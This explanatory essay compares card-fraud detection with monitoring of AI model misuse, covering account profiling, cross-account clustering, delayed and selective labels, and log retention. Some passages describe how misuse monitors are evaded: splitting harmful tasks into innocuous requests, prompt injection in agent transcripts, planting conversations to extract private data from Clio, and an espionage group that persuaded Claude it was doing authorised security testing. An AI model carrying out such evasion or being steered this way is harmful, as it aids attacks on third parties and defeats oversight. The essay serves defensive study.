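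They measured savings as the value of the fraud the model stopped, minus the cost of handling its alerts, divided by the value of all the fraud. The test data were 236,735 European payments from the part of the business with the most fraud, where about 1.5% of payments were fraudulent. According to one passage of the paper, adding the basic summaries doubled average savings, but another passage gives an increase of 201%, which would triple them. Adding the finer groupings and a measure of whether the customer usually shops at that hour brought the increase to 287%.

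According to *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), developers have to keep refining such profiles while they build a model, and the live system has to handle them efficiently. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues cautioned that recalculating hundreds of figures for each new payment might take too long.

Comparing customers only with their own past can also mislead, because almost everyone's spending looks abnormal just before Christmas. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues (2008) compared each account with a group of accounts that had previously behaved like it. If the whole group starts buying toys in December, the method raises no alarm, but an account that departs sharply from its group looks suspicious.

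All of this carries over best to stolen AI accounts. Fawcett and Provost called cloning a "superimposition" fraud because the thief's use is added to the customer's regular use, and every account in their test began with thirty days guaranteed free of fraud. The extortionists who used a company's stolen access key for three weeks fit that description. An account opened to run scams has no honest period for a monitor to learn from, so a profile of its first month would record scamming as normal. Comparing the account with a peer group suits this case better. If a customer claims to be a translation agency, for instance, its account use should resemble that of other translation agencies.

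### Adding up flags

Suppose, as before, that one account in 100,000 is misusing a model. Suppose also that a weekly check flags 60% of those accounts and 2% of innocent ones (both percentages are invented). A misuser is then 30 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent user, so by Bayes' rule each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 30.

| Weeks flagged in a row | Odds of misuse | Probability |
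|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 30 to 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 900 to 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27,000 to 100,000 | 21% |
| 4 | 810,000 to 100,000 | 89% |

A single flag from a crude weekly check is almost no evidence of misuse, but flags four weeks in a row are strong evidence. If 100 of 10 million accounts belonged to misusers, about 13 misusers and one or two innocent people would be flagged four weeks in a row.

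Weeks without a flag are also evidence. An innocent account goes unflagged in 98% of weeks and a misuser's account in 40%, so each week without a flag divides the odds of misuse by about 2.5. An account with four flags in ten weeks has only a 3.6% probability of misuse, compared with 89% for an account with four flags in four weeks. A provider that only counted flags would treat the two accounts alike, repeating the mistake that Hand described.

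The calculation wrongly assumes that an innocent person's flags are independent from week to week. A crime novelist who sets off the check this week will be writing the same novel next week, and a security tester's job is to attack her clients' systems. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million users do work of this kind, and that the check flags them in 60% of weeks, the same rate as for misusers. The false-positive rate over all innocent users rises only from 2% to 2.06%, so a one-week trial on random accounts would probably miss the problem. But after four weeks the check has flagged about 1,300 of these people every time, along with the same 13 misusers, so the probability of misuse after four flags is about 1% instead of 89%.

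Running the same check for more weeks cannot raise the probability much further. The check cannot tell the 100 misusers from 10,000 innocent users, so the probability never gets past 1%. Comparing users with their own past would clear the novelist, whose flags are nothing new, but it would also clear a misuser who has behaved the same way since opening the account. Doing better requires a different kind of evidence, such as who pays for the account, which other accounts resemble it, or where the model's output ends up.

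### Harm spread over one conversation

Evidence can also accumulate inside a single conversation. A user may split a harmful task into smaller requests that each look innocent, then combine the answers. AI agents make such conversations longer, since an agent may send dozens of messages and commands during one task. A monitor that reads each message separately may find nothing wrong with any of them.

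*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tests monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. The transcripts cover split-up requests and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that someone else's agent will read.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Split-up requests, harmful | 582 |
| Split-up requests, harmless counterparts | 583 |
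| Harmful requests with harmless ones mixed in | 582 |
| Harmful requests that the agent refuses | 1,644 |
| Prompt injection, carried out or refused | 2,828 |

The harmful tasks came from earlier safety datasets, which had split each task into three to thirteen requests. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the results of its commands.

The team then ran 17 monitor set-ups on the transcripts. Fourteen used general-purpose language models with different instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. Most of the language models scored a conversation from 1 to 10 as it unfolded. Some were given one message at a time, while others were given everything so far. Some judged whether the conversation sounded harmful, while others judged whether the agent's latest action was harmful. The researchers repeated three of the set-ups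 on eight more models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

One study tested whether a monitor flagged a harmful transcript at all and whether its first flag fell within a "harm window", which runs from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until the action that completes the user's goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends off the stolen data at message 68, so a first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 counts as on time. A flag at message 1 would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

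The table gives results for five set-ups on Gemma 4. The ranking score (AUC) is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the other columns, the researchers allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split-up: ranking score | Split-up: flagged at all | Split-up: flagged in the window | Injection: ranking score | Injection: flagged in the window |
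|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reply; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 62% |
| Whole conversation; its overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None within the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 95% |
| Passages that another model has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 90% |
| User messages and tool results only | 0.95 | 94% | 14% | 0.51 | None within the 10% limit |

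Reading the whole conversation raised detection of split-up requests from 78% to 96%, which supports the fraud researchers' case for looking at history. But the monitor that judged overall intent performed close to chance on prompt injection, where text from outside sounds harmful whether or not the agent obeys it. Judging the agent's latest action in the context of the whole conversation worked for both split-up requests and prompt injection.

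Every set-up timed its first flag poorly on split-up requests, almost always flagging too early. Pramod and colleagues found that many early flags fell on preparatory steps, and that one of the 21 they examined came before anything harmful had happened. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as on time raised the timing scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. The published scores are somewhat too high because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 points on average.

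How much a flag's timing matters depends on how the provider responds. An agent that has emailed stolen data cannot retrieve it, so a provider that wants to interrupt the task needs a flag inside the window. An investigator who opens the account the next morning reads the whole conversation, so a flag that came ten messages early does little harm. Hand similarly criticised the credit organisation's measure for ignoring how many fraudulent payments went through before the first alarm.

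In the transcripts of refused requests, the conversation follows a harmful one up to some point, and then the agent declines. On most models, the monitors that judge actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, far over the 10% limit. Most models that read the whole conversation for intent rated the refusal message itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because the agent did no harm. That is right if a flag interrupts the conversation, but less clear if it is used to judge the account. A request for help with a crime is evidence of what the user wants even if the model refuses, and a monitor that ignored refusals would miss it.

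The researchers cautioned that the high ranking scores do not prove these monitors are ready to control real traffic. One model wrote all the conversations, and other models labelled where most of the harm began. When two labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message 67.5% of the time. The benchmark also provides little evidence about attackers who know a monitor is there and write to evade it. The 10% limit on false positives is very loose. With one misuser in 100,000, a monitor that caught 94% of misuse and flagged 10% of everything else would raise more than 10,000 false alerts for each true one.

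### Groups of accounts

Some misuse is hard to see even in an account's full history, because the offender has spread it over many accounts. Fraud teams therefore look for things the accounts share. Fawcett and Provost described an early example of this for cloned phones, in which carriers kept a list of the numbers that thieves had dialled. Their own version removed any number that an honest subscriber had also called. A phone that made enough calls to the listed numbers raised an alarm, even if its own pattern of use was normal.

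The same method works with a payment card, a device, a postal address or an internet address. An investigator can draw each account as a point and join two points whenever the accounts share one of these. Accounts that looked unrelated then form clusters, and one confirmed offender is a reason to examine the rest of the cluster. A link is weaker evidence when innocent people often share the same thing. Thousands of students may use one university's internet address, and an employer may put 300 staff accounts on one card. It is much harder to explain why 40 supposedly unrelated people pay with the same card.

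Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest published AI case of this kind. It reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges | What tied the accounts together or to the company |
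|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and synchronised timing; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data with complete reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A classifier that reads one prompt at a time could not have caught this, because nothing in any single prompt was suspicious.

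Using many accounts also helped to hide the copying. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types and came in by several routes, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. This makes shared infrastructure weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same operation, because a reseller's ordinary customers would share it with the copiers.

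Anthropic said it was highly confident in its attributions and that, in some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms. But it competes with the companies it named, and it described the kinds of evidence it had without publishing the account data. It also didn't estimate how many innocent accounts its detection tools had flagged or how many networks they had missed. It has since built more tools to find coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks for the education, research and start-up programmes that offenders exploited most, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

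Shared cards and addresses reveal a group only if its members are careless enough to share them. A group can also be found by what its members ask for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system that does this without anyone reading the conversations. One model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar, and sorts them into clusters. A second model gives each cluster a title and a summary, and a final check removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. Staff see only the remaining clusters, on a searchable map.

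Clio's users don't have to specify in advance what it should look for. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics the team knew, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On real traffic, it revealed a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Each request was ordinary writing work, and the activity looked odd only when the requests were grouped together. Anthropic banned the network. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find subjects on which the existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

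Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, to protect the people in it. A lone misuser therefore never appears in its results, however dangerous they are. The method of Sumers and colleagues covers that case by summarising one user's exchanges together, and it can be used alongside Clio.

The privacy protection is weaker than it first seemed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could add specially written conversations to the data and then recover the person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases. The attacker's answers were almost always right, and Clio's own privacy check missed major leaks.

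Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, acknowledged the risk and described stricter filtering and limits on access. In August 2026 it opened the system to some outside researchers after testers in an external audit failed to identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not considered an attacker who plants conversations. Lowering the minimum cluster size would help Anthropic find smaller groups of misusers, but such an attacker would then need to plant fewer conversations.

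## Labels that arrive late or never

Developers can train and test a monitor of messages, accounts or clusters only on cases that somebody has correctly labeled. A bank gets most of these labels from its customers, sometimes months after the payment. An AI company has no comparable source, and the labels it does get may arrive after it has deleted the conversations they refer to.

### The chargeback as a label

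A bank gets a fraud label from a chargeback, the reversal of a disputed payment, only after the cardholder notices the fraud. The delay depends on how often cardholders check their statements, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues noted that the paperwork after a complaint can add considerably to it. Some disputes arrive within days and others after months, so researchers use different cut-offs. *Temporal Knowledge Distillation for Time-Sensitive Financial Services Applications* (2023) assumed a month because the claims process is partly manual. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), disputes and related signals at Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, can take 120 days or more to arrive.

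Some fraud never leads to a dispute because the cardholder overlooks it, and after the waiting period the bank trains its model on those payments as if they were genuine. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent and cardholders miss a tenth of those, only about one "genuine" label in 5,000 is wrong. But the errors are concentrated among the frauds that people are least likely to notice, such as small payments to a shop with a familiar name, so the model learns that such payments are safe.

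Other disputes are false. A cardholder may not recognise a shop's trading name on the statement, may not know that her son used the card, or may simply want to keep the goods and get the money back. Banks and merchants call this "friendly fraud". These payments are part of the customer's normal shopping, so labelling them as fraud makes the model more suspicious of honest customers. The bank often has only the cardholder's word, which makes such cases hard to count.

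### From first fraud to blocked card

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the time on a live system from each compromised card's first fraudulent payment until the card was blocked. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Blocking the large majority took a week to ten days. These figures leave out frauds that nobody noticed.

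More than 90% of the compromised accounts made at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% made three. Nguyen and colleagues proposed using those later payments as evidence while the bank waits for a label. For example, a first payment in a foreign country may look like theft, but if every following payment comes from the same area, the customer is probably travelling. On a dataset of more than 30 million payments, a neural network that used both earlier and later payments found more frauds and more compromised cards than one that used only earlier payments. An AI company could do the same by rescoring yesterday's conversation with today's as added evidence.

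### Fresh verdicts and old labels

Each evening a bank has two sets of labels. One comes from investigators, who have just checked a small number of mostly suspicious cards. The other covers payments from a week or more ago, nearly all of which count as genuine. This older set is enormous but may reflect schemes that thieves have since dropped. The simplest approach is to train one classifier on both sets, but the old labels then outweigh the fresh ones.

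Dal Pozzolo and colleagues kept the two sets apart. In their main experiment, investigators could check 100 cards a day, and every payment received its final label after seven days. Each day the procedure ran as follows:

1. Train one classifier only on the investigators' verdicts from the last 15 days.
2. Train another on all payments from the eight days before the most recent week, using the labels that have since arrived.
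3. Score each new payment with both classifiers and take the average.
4. Send the 100 riskiest cards to the investigators, and use their verdicts in the next round of training.

Only payments with an average score close to 1 reach the investigators, so a payment needs a high score from both classifiers. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried giving one classifier more weight, but even the best weights for each day, chosen in hindsight, hardly improved on a plain average.

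They tested the method on 76.6 million online payments made by European cardholders from September 2013 to January 2014 and from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent. They measured card precision, the share of the 100 checked cards that were truly compromised. The table gives the average number of compromised cards found per day.

| Labels used for training | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
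|---|---|---|
| Old labels only | 21 | 25 |
| Old labels and fresh verdicts, pooled | 22 | 25 |
| Fresh verdicts only | 32 | 32 |
| Two classifiers, scores averaged | 35 | 37 |
| Correct labels for every payment of the last week (impossible in practice) | 25 | 30 |

Pooling the fresh verdicts with the old labels barely helped. Training a separate classifier on each led investigators to 12 or 13 more compromised cards a day for the same amount of work. When the researchers lengthened the delay to 15 days and used 30 days of verdicts, the two-classifier method found 38 cards a day in both periods, against 25 for pooling. These figures are averages, and daily results varied widely because every method did better on days when thieves had compromised more cards.

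Surprisingly, the two-classifier method also beat a classifier trained on correct labels for every recent payment. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explained that a classifier gets better at ranking the riskiest cards by learning from cases of similar risk. The advantage disappears when the task is to rank all payments. In the later period, the chance that a random fraud scored above a random genuine payment was 96% for the classifier with every label, 94% for the two-classifier method, and only 87% for the classifier trained on fresh verdicts alone, which covered only cases the system had already picked out.

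### Failure with no label to show it

While a bank waits for labels, its model may get worse without anyone knowing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the blind period and examines how much a bank can learn from indirect signs, or proxies. It describes seven kinds of proxy, including shifts in the model's scores, shifts in the payments, changes in the model's confidence, disagreement between models, and complaint rates.

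Solozobov tested the first three of these on a public set of 590,540 online payments, training a simple model on the first thirty days and using the proxies to track it through five more thirty-day periods. In separate copies of the data, Solozobov added random noise to three payment fields, added noise and changed some fraud labels, or relabelled frauds as genuine without changing the payments. The quality of the evidence about the model was scored from 0 to 1, based on how many payments had labels, how old the labels were, how well the model was doing and how closely the payments resembled the training data. Solozobov calculated this score once with the true labels and once with the proxies in their place.

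| What changed | Periods in which the proxies showed it | Final score, from proxies | Final score, from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | 0.294 | 0.167 |
| Payments | 5 of 5 | 0.105 | 0.121 |
| Payments and labels | 5 of 5 | 0.159 | 0.037 |
| Labels only | 0 of 5 | 0.294 | 0.008 |

The result in the last row was certain in advance, because any proxy gives the same score on identical payments, however badly the model is now doing. The perfect results in the middle rows make the proxy look better than it would at a bank. A change counted as detected if the score fell more than 0.05 below the score of the unaltered copy, which a bank doesn't have. Even when nothing changed, the proxy score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five periods as the labels aged and covered a smaller share of payments.

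Card thieves can exploit this limit by making their purchases look like an honest customer's. Solozobov concluded that proxies can't replace regular checks of what really happened.

One of the untested proxies estimates the final number of frauds from the labels that arrive early. Suppose a bank normally blocks 30% of compromised cards within a day. If it has blocked 60 of Monday's cards by Tuesday, it can expect about 200 in the end. But if the model has deteriorated and the bank now blocks only 15% within a day, it will have blocked 30 of the same 200 cards. It will then estimate a total of 100 and wrongly conclude that fraud has halved. The method works only while detection speed stays the same, and a failing model changes that speed.

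### What stands in for the chargeback

An AI company may never learn that its model was misused, because victims rarely know that a model was involved, let alone which one. A bank can treat a customer's silence as evidence that a payment was genuine, but an AI company learns very little from a lack of complaints.

Suppose that one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that 90% of victims complain within the waiting period. After that period, an undisputed payment has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent. Suppose also that one AI account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser and that outsiders ever report only 1% of misusers. If nobody has reported an account after a long wait, the chance that it belongs to a misuser has fallen only from 1 in 100,000 to 0.99 in 100,000.

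Most labels must therefore come from the company's own investigators. A monitor trained on those labels would be in a similar position to the classifier trained only on fresh verdicts, which did well at the top of the list and poorly elsewhere. The company could build a second training set by assuming that all unflagged accounts are innocent. Misuse is so rare that this assumption would nearly always be right, but any misuse the monitor had missed would be labeled innocent.

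Outsiders can supply some of the missing labels. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service and an AI company see different parts of such a scheme, so a tip from one can help the other confirm misuse by an account that looked ordinary. Security firms that investigate break-ins and police who seize suspects' computers can provide similar tips, though an arrest may come many months after the conversations.

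Investigators can also look for the harm themselves. In a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user had described tactics aimed at dissidents and critics of China, and the investigators found public online activity consistent with some of those tactics. This is a weaker label than one from a cardholder, who can usually say at once whether she made a payment. Another company may hold other evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that offenders rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

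Companies that rely on published reports wait longest for labels. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company had disrupted since December 2025, so some cases became public about nine months later. Anthropic shared intelligence on some of these cases with industry partners, who would have received it sooner.

### A timeline of one espionage campaign

One published case gives enough dates for a rough measurement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude's programming agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies its models' dangerous abilities, gave Congress further details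 on 17 December 2025. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

| Stage | What Anthropic disclosed | What its report and Graham's statement leave open |
|---|---|---|
| First activity | Within the two weeks before detection, so probably in the first half of September 2025 | The exact date, when the group opened its accounts, and how long it prepared |
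| Detection | Mid-September, when an automated system prompted an immediate human investigation | Which of its systems raised the alarm |
| Shutdown | Over the next ten days, with each account banned as investigators found it | The number of accounts and the date of the last ban |
| Publication | November 2025 | Whether the intruders still had access to any of their targets |

The two-week figure counts from what Graham called the "first confirmed offensive activity". The true delay would be longer if the group had started preparing earlier, or had carried out an earlier attack that investigators could not confirm. The group had at most about 24 days from that first confirmed attack to the end of the ten days.

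That is slow compared with the pace of the attacks. In one example from Anthropic's report, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In another, copying and sorting a database took two to six hours. Closing the accounts may not have ended the harm, because Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams.

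When asked at the hearing why detection took two weeks, Graham said the attackers had hidden the origin of their traffic behind a private network and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless separately. They had also persuaded Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic said it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, which suggests that a smaller or slower campaign might have gone on for longer.

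The investigation started without a complaint from a victim. Anthropic notified the organisations its customer had attacked, whereas in a chargeback the victim reports the fraud. Two weeks therefore measures how fast the company's monitoring worked on one large campaign that it chose to publish, and is little guide to cases that depend on an outside tip.

### Logs that expire before the label arrives

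A label that arrives after the conversation has been deleted is of little use. Investigators can't check it against what the user wrote, look for accounts that made similar requests, or add the case to the examples that train the next classifier.

Anthropic now requires thirty days of log storage for its most capable models, which would have been just enough for the espionage campaign. If the company had deleted each log after exactly thirty days, the logs of the first confirmed attacks would have been about six days from deletion when the ten days of bans ended. Thirty days would also cover most of the card delays that Nguyen and colleagues measured, but not the 120 days that some labels take at Stripe.

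When a provider stores nothing for a business customer, even a label that arrives the next day may be too late. Newer arrangements only partly solve this. If Anthropic's logs are in storage that the customer controls, Anthropic will probably need the customer's cooperation to check a late tip. OpenAI's planned system would look for patterns across interactions without storing the text. It could raise an alert at the time, but it could not recover a conversation it had classified as harmless.

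A company could keep flagged conversations for longer and delete the rest on schedule. But a late label is most valuable when it exposes something the monitor missed, and this policy would delete those conversations. Freezing an account's logs as soon as a tip arrives has the same weakness, because it saves only the logs that haven't been deleted yet. Keeping short summaries after deleting the full text would help more. But a summary of someone's questions about an illness or a divorce is still private, and it helps only if it includes the detail that later turns out to matter.

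### The case for deleting

Keeping logs longer mostly affects innocent people. At a provider with 10 million accounts and 100 misusers, keeping logs for a year instead of a month means storing twelve times as much text from 9,999,900 people who have done nothing wrong. Stored text can be stolen, read by staff without good reason, or demanded by a court.

The last of these risks is real. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations to look for users getting around its paywall. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI objected that tens of millions of these conversations came from people with no connection to the dispute, and said the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion. The sample went back to December 2022, so some conversations were almost three years old. OpenAI had its own reasons to resist, the Times would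 have been legally bound to keep the material private, and OpenAI planned to remove names and other identifying details. Still, the Times could not have demanded the conversations if they had already been deleted.

The benefits of longer storage are harder to estimate because they depend on how many useful tips arrive after the logs are deleted, and without the logs a company can't easily tell which tips it could have confirmed. On this evidence, keeping logs for thirty days looks defensible for ordinary accounts, because it gives the company's own monitoring time to work. A longer period would be easier to justify for a narrow group, such as accounts with access to the most dangerous abilities, than for everyone.

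OpenAI's long-term plan goes further than deletion. In the same November 2025 statement, it said it was developing client-side encryption for ChatGPT, which would encrypt messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. OpenAI said it would share more details later, including on the protections it was still building.

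If investigators could not open old conversations, the automated check would have to recognise misuse when it happened. The company could not run an improved classifier over last month's messages to see what the previous one had missed. It might still close an account after a late tip, using payment details or connection records, but it could not use the conversations as training examples.

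## Learning only from the cases that were reviewed

Even with longer storage and faster labels, an AI company would have verdicts mainly on accounts that its monitor had flagged. A new monitor trained on those verdicts would learn from a sample that the previous monitor selected.

### The feedback loop

The cycle has four steps:

1. The monitor scores every account and sends the highest scorers to investigators.
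2. The investigators record each account they read as misuse or innocent.
3. The company trains a new monitor on these verdicts and counts the accounts that nobody read as innocent.
4. The new monitor scores the next batch of accounts.

Suppose scammers who used to ask for fake police letters start asking for polite customer-service scripts to read out while posing as a bank. The scripts resemble ordinary office work and score low, so no investigator reads them, and step 3 adds them to the training data as examples of innocent use. The next monitor will probably score them even lower, and the company's records will contain no case of this scam, however common it becomes.

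Meanwhile, precision can improve. Suppose the two checks at the provider with 10 million accounts and 100 misusers together produce 81 true alerts and 100 false ones, and retraining then halves the false alerts each quarter. The monitor still catches 81% of the familiar misuse but none of the new kind.

| Quarter | Familiar misusers | Misusers of the new kind | Misusers flagged | False alerts | Precision | Recall |
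|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 81 | 100 | 45% | 81% |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 50 | 57% | 54% |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 49 | 25 | 66% | 33% |

The company can see only the flagged misusers, the false alerts and the precision. From these it would conclude that its monitor is making fewer mistakes and that misuse has fallen by 40%, when the number of misusers has actually risen by half. Calculating recall from its own labels wouldn't reveal the error, because every labeled misuser was flagged and recall would therefore be 100%.

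Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court can observe whether a defendant misses the trial date only if a judge releases that person, so the known outcomes come from the defendants judges chose to release. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists similar cases in medical testing, hiring, financial auditing and social media moderation.

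Selective labels also make it hard to tell whether a new monitor is better than the old one. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for this comparison come from the decision system that the new one is meant to improve. If a better monitor flags the fake bank's scripts, which the old one missed, the old records list those accounts as innocent, so the comparison counts the correct flags as false alarms.

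Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing far more people than others. Roughly, an analyst takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released and lets the model detain the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how many of the rest failed to appear with the stricter judge's results. The method doesn't carry over well to AI misuse, because a company that leaves an account open may never learn what its owner did.

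Statistical corrections need some labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can determine how well a decision rule performs if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same recorded facts, whether a case gets a label must not depend on what that label would be. Every kind of case must also have some chance of getting a label, a condition called overlap. A monitor with a fixed threshold violates overlap because accounts that score below the threshold have no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

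### Blocked payments

Card companies face another form of this problem. If a bank blocks a payment, nobody can dispute it, so the bank never learns whether it stopped a thief or an honest customer.

Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a talk about fraud detection at Stripe, described what happens to a firm that ignores this. The firm trains its first model on payments that nobody has blocked. The model works well, and the firm uses it to block every payment that scores above 50. A year later, the firm trains a new model the same way, and it performs much worse. The first model had removed most of the obvious fraud from the data. Fraudsters also change their behaviour, but Manapat said that doesn't explain so large a drop. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, also about Stripe, warned that models trained only on unblocked payments would "forget"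 how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked.

A large part of the data can lack labels. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training set drawn from eBay's payments in February 2026, with about 2.06 million labeled approved payments and 3.91 million unlabeled blocked ones. This mix doesn't reflect the share of payments that eBay blocks.

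### Letting some suspected fraud through

Manapat's remedy is to let a small random share of suspicious payments go ahead and see what happens. In his invented example, a firm processes a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. Instead, it allows a random 5% of those.

| Score | Payments | Allowed, so outcome known | Frauds seen | Weight | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
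| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20 payments, so the 4,000 frauds among them represent about 80,000 frauds above the threshold. The model's recall is therefore 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the firm would have divided 4,000 by 14,000 and reported 29%. The same weights apply in training, where each released payment counts 20 times.

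Releasing every suspicious payment with the same probability wastes money, since a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommended releasing many payments that score just above 50 and very few at the top, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Each released payment then gets a weight of one divided by its chance of release. A risk team can treat the losses as a research budget of, for example, $10,000 a month, and use the records of released payments to test any number of new models and thresholds without putting them into operation.

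The method has two practical problems. A thief whose card is declined will often try again, so the attempts are not independent, and a firm should release or block the whole checkout session. Very large weights also make the estimates unstable. Stripe's precision and recall figures over a rolling 90-day window jumped about as heavily weighted payments entered and left the window, because a single payment could stand for 10,000 others.

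Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, put late labels, withheld labels and random checks into one formula. For an event at time k, the label is available at a later time t if

[k + Δ ≤ t] × A = 1

Here Δ is the delay before the label arrives, and the bracket equals 1 if that delay has passed and 0 otherwise. A equals 1 if anyone ever supplies a label and 0 otherwise. A slow chargeback has a large Δ, and a blocked payment has A = 0. A random check sets A to 1 with a known probability, regardless of the model's score for the payment.

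They tested ways to fill the gaps on the public card data from Brussels. They simulated a system that learns the outcome of every approved payment but only a random 10% of those the model flagged. One method used the available labels as they were. Another weighted each label by the inverse of its chance of being available, as Manapat did. A third replaced each missing label with the model's estimated probability of fraud, calibrated against the labels that had arrived. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each method's recall and the true figure, averaged over 15 runs.

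| Method | No delay | Average delay of 300 payments | Average delay of 900 payments for frauds, 100 for genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available labels only | −42.6 | −41.6 | −42.2 |
| Weighting | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Calibrated estimates | −1.0 | −14.0 | −13.7 |

Weighting came close to the truth in every case. Calibrated estimates did so only when labels arrived at once, and the delays tested were very short. In that dataset, 300 payments take about three minutes, while real chargebacks take weeks. Uncalibrated estimates were useless. They put the model's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) at 0.95 when the true value was 0.01. Every missing label belonged to a payment that the model had called fraudulent, so the estimate in effect used the model's own predictions to judge whether they were correct.

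Recall in the first row is far too low because the simulated bank sees all the frauds it missed and only a tenth of those it caught. An AI company instead has verdicts on the misuse it caught and very few on the misuse it missed, so its labels make recall look too high. Weighting would correct either error only if every case has some chance of being checked. Prati and de Faria note that if nobody ever checks a region, no one can tell whether the estimates for it are any good.

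The checks also have to be random. In an artificial dataset, Prati and de Faria gave flagged frauds a 30% chance of being checked and flagged genuine cases a 5% chance, as might happen if reviewers picked the cases that looked worst. Weighting that did not account for this difference overstated recall by 23 points.

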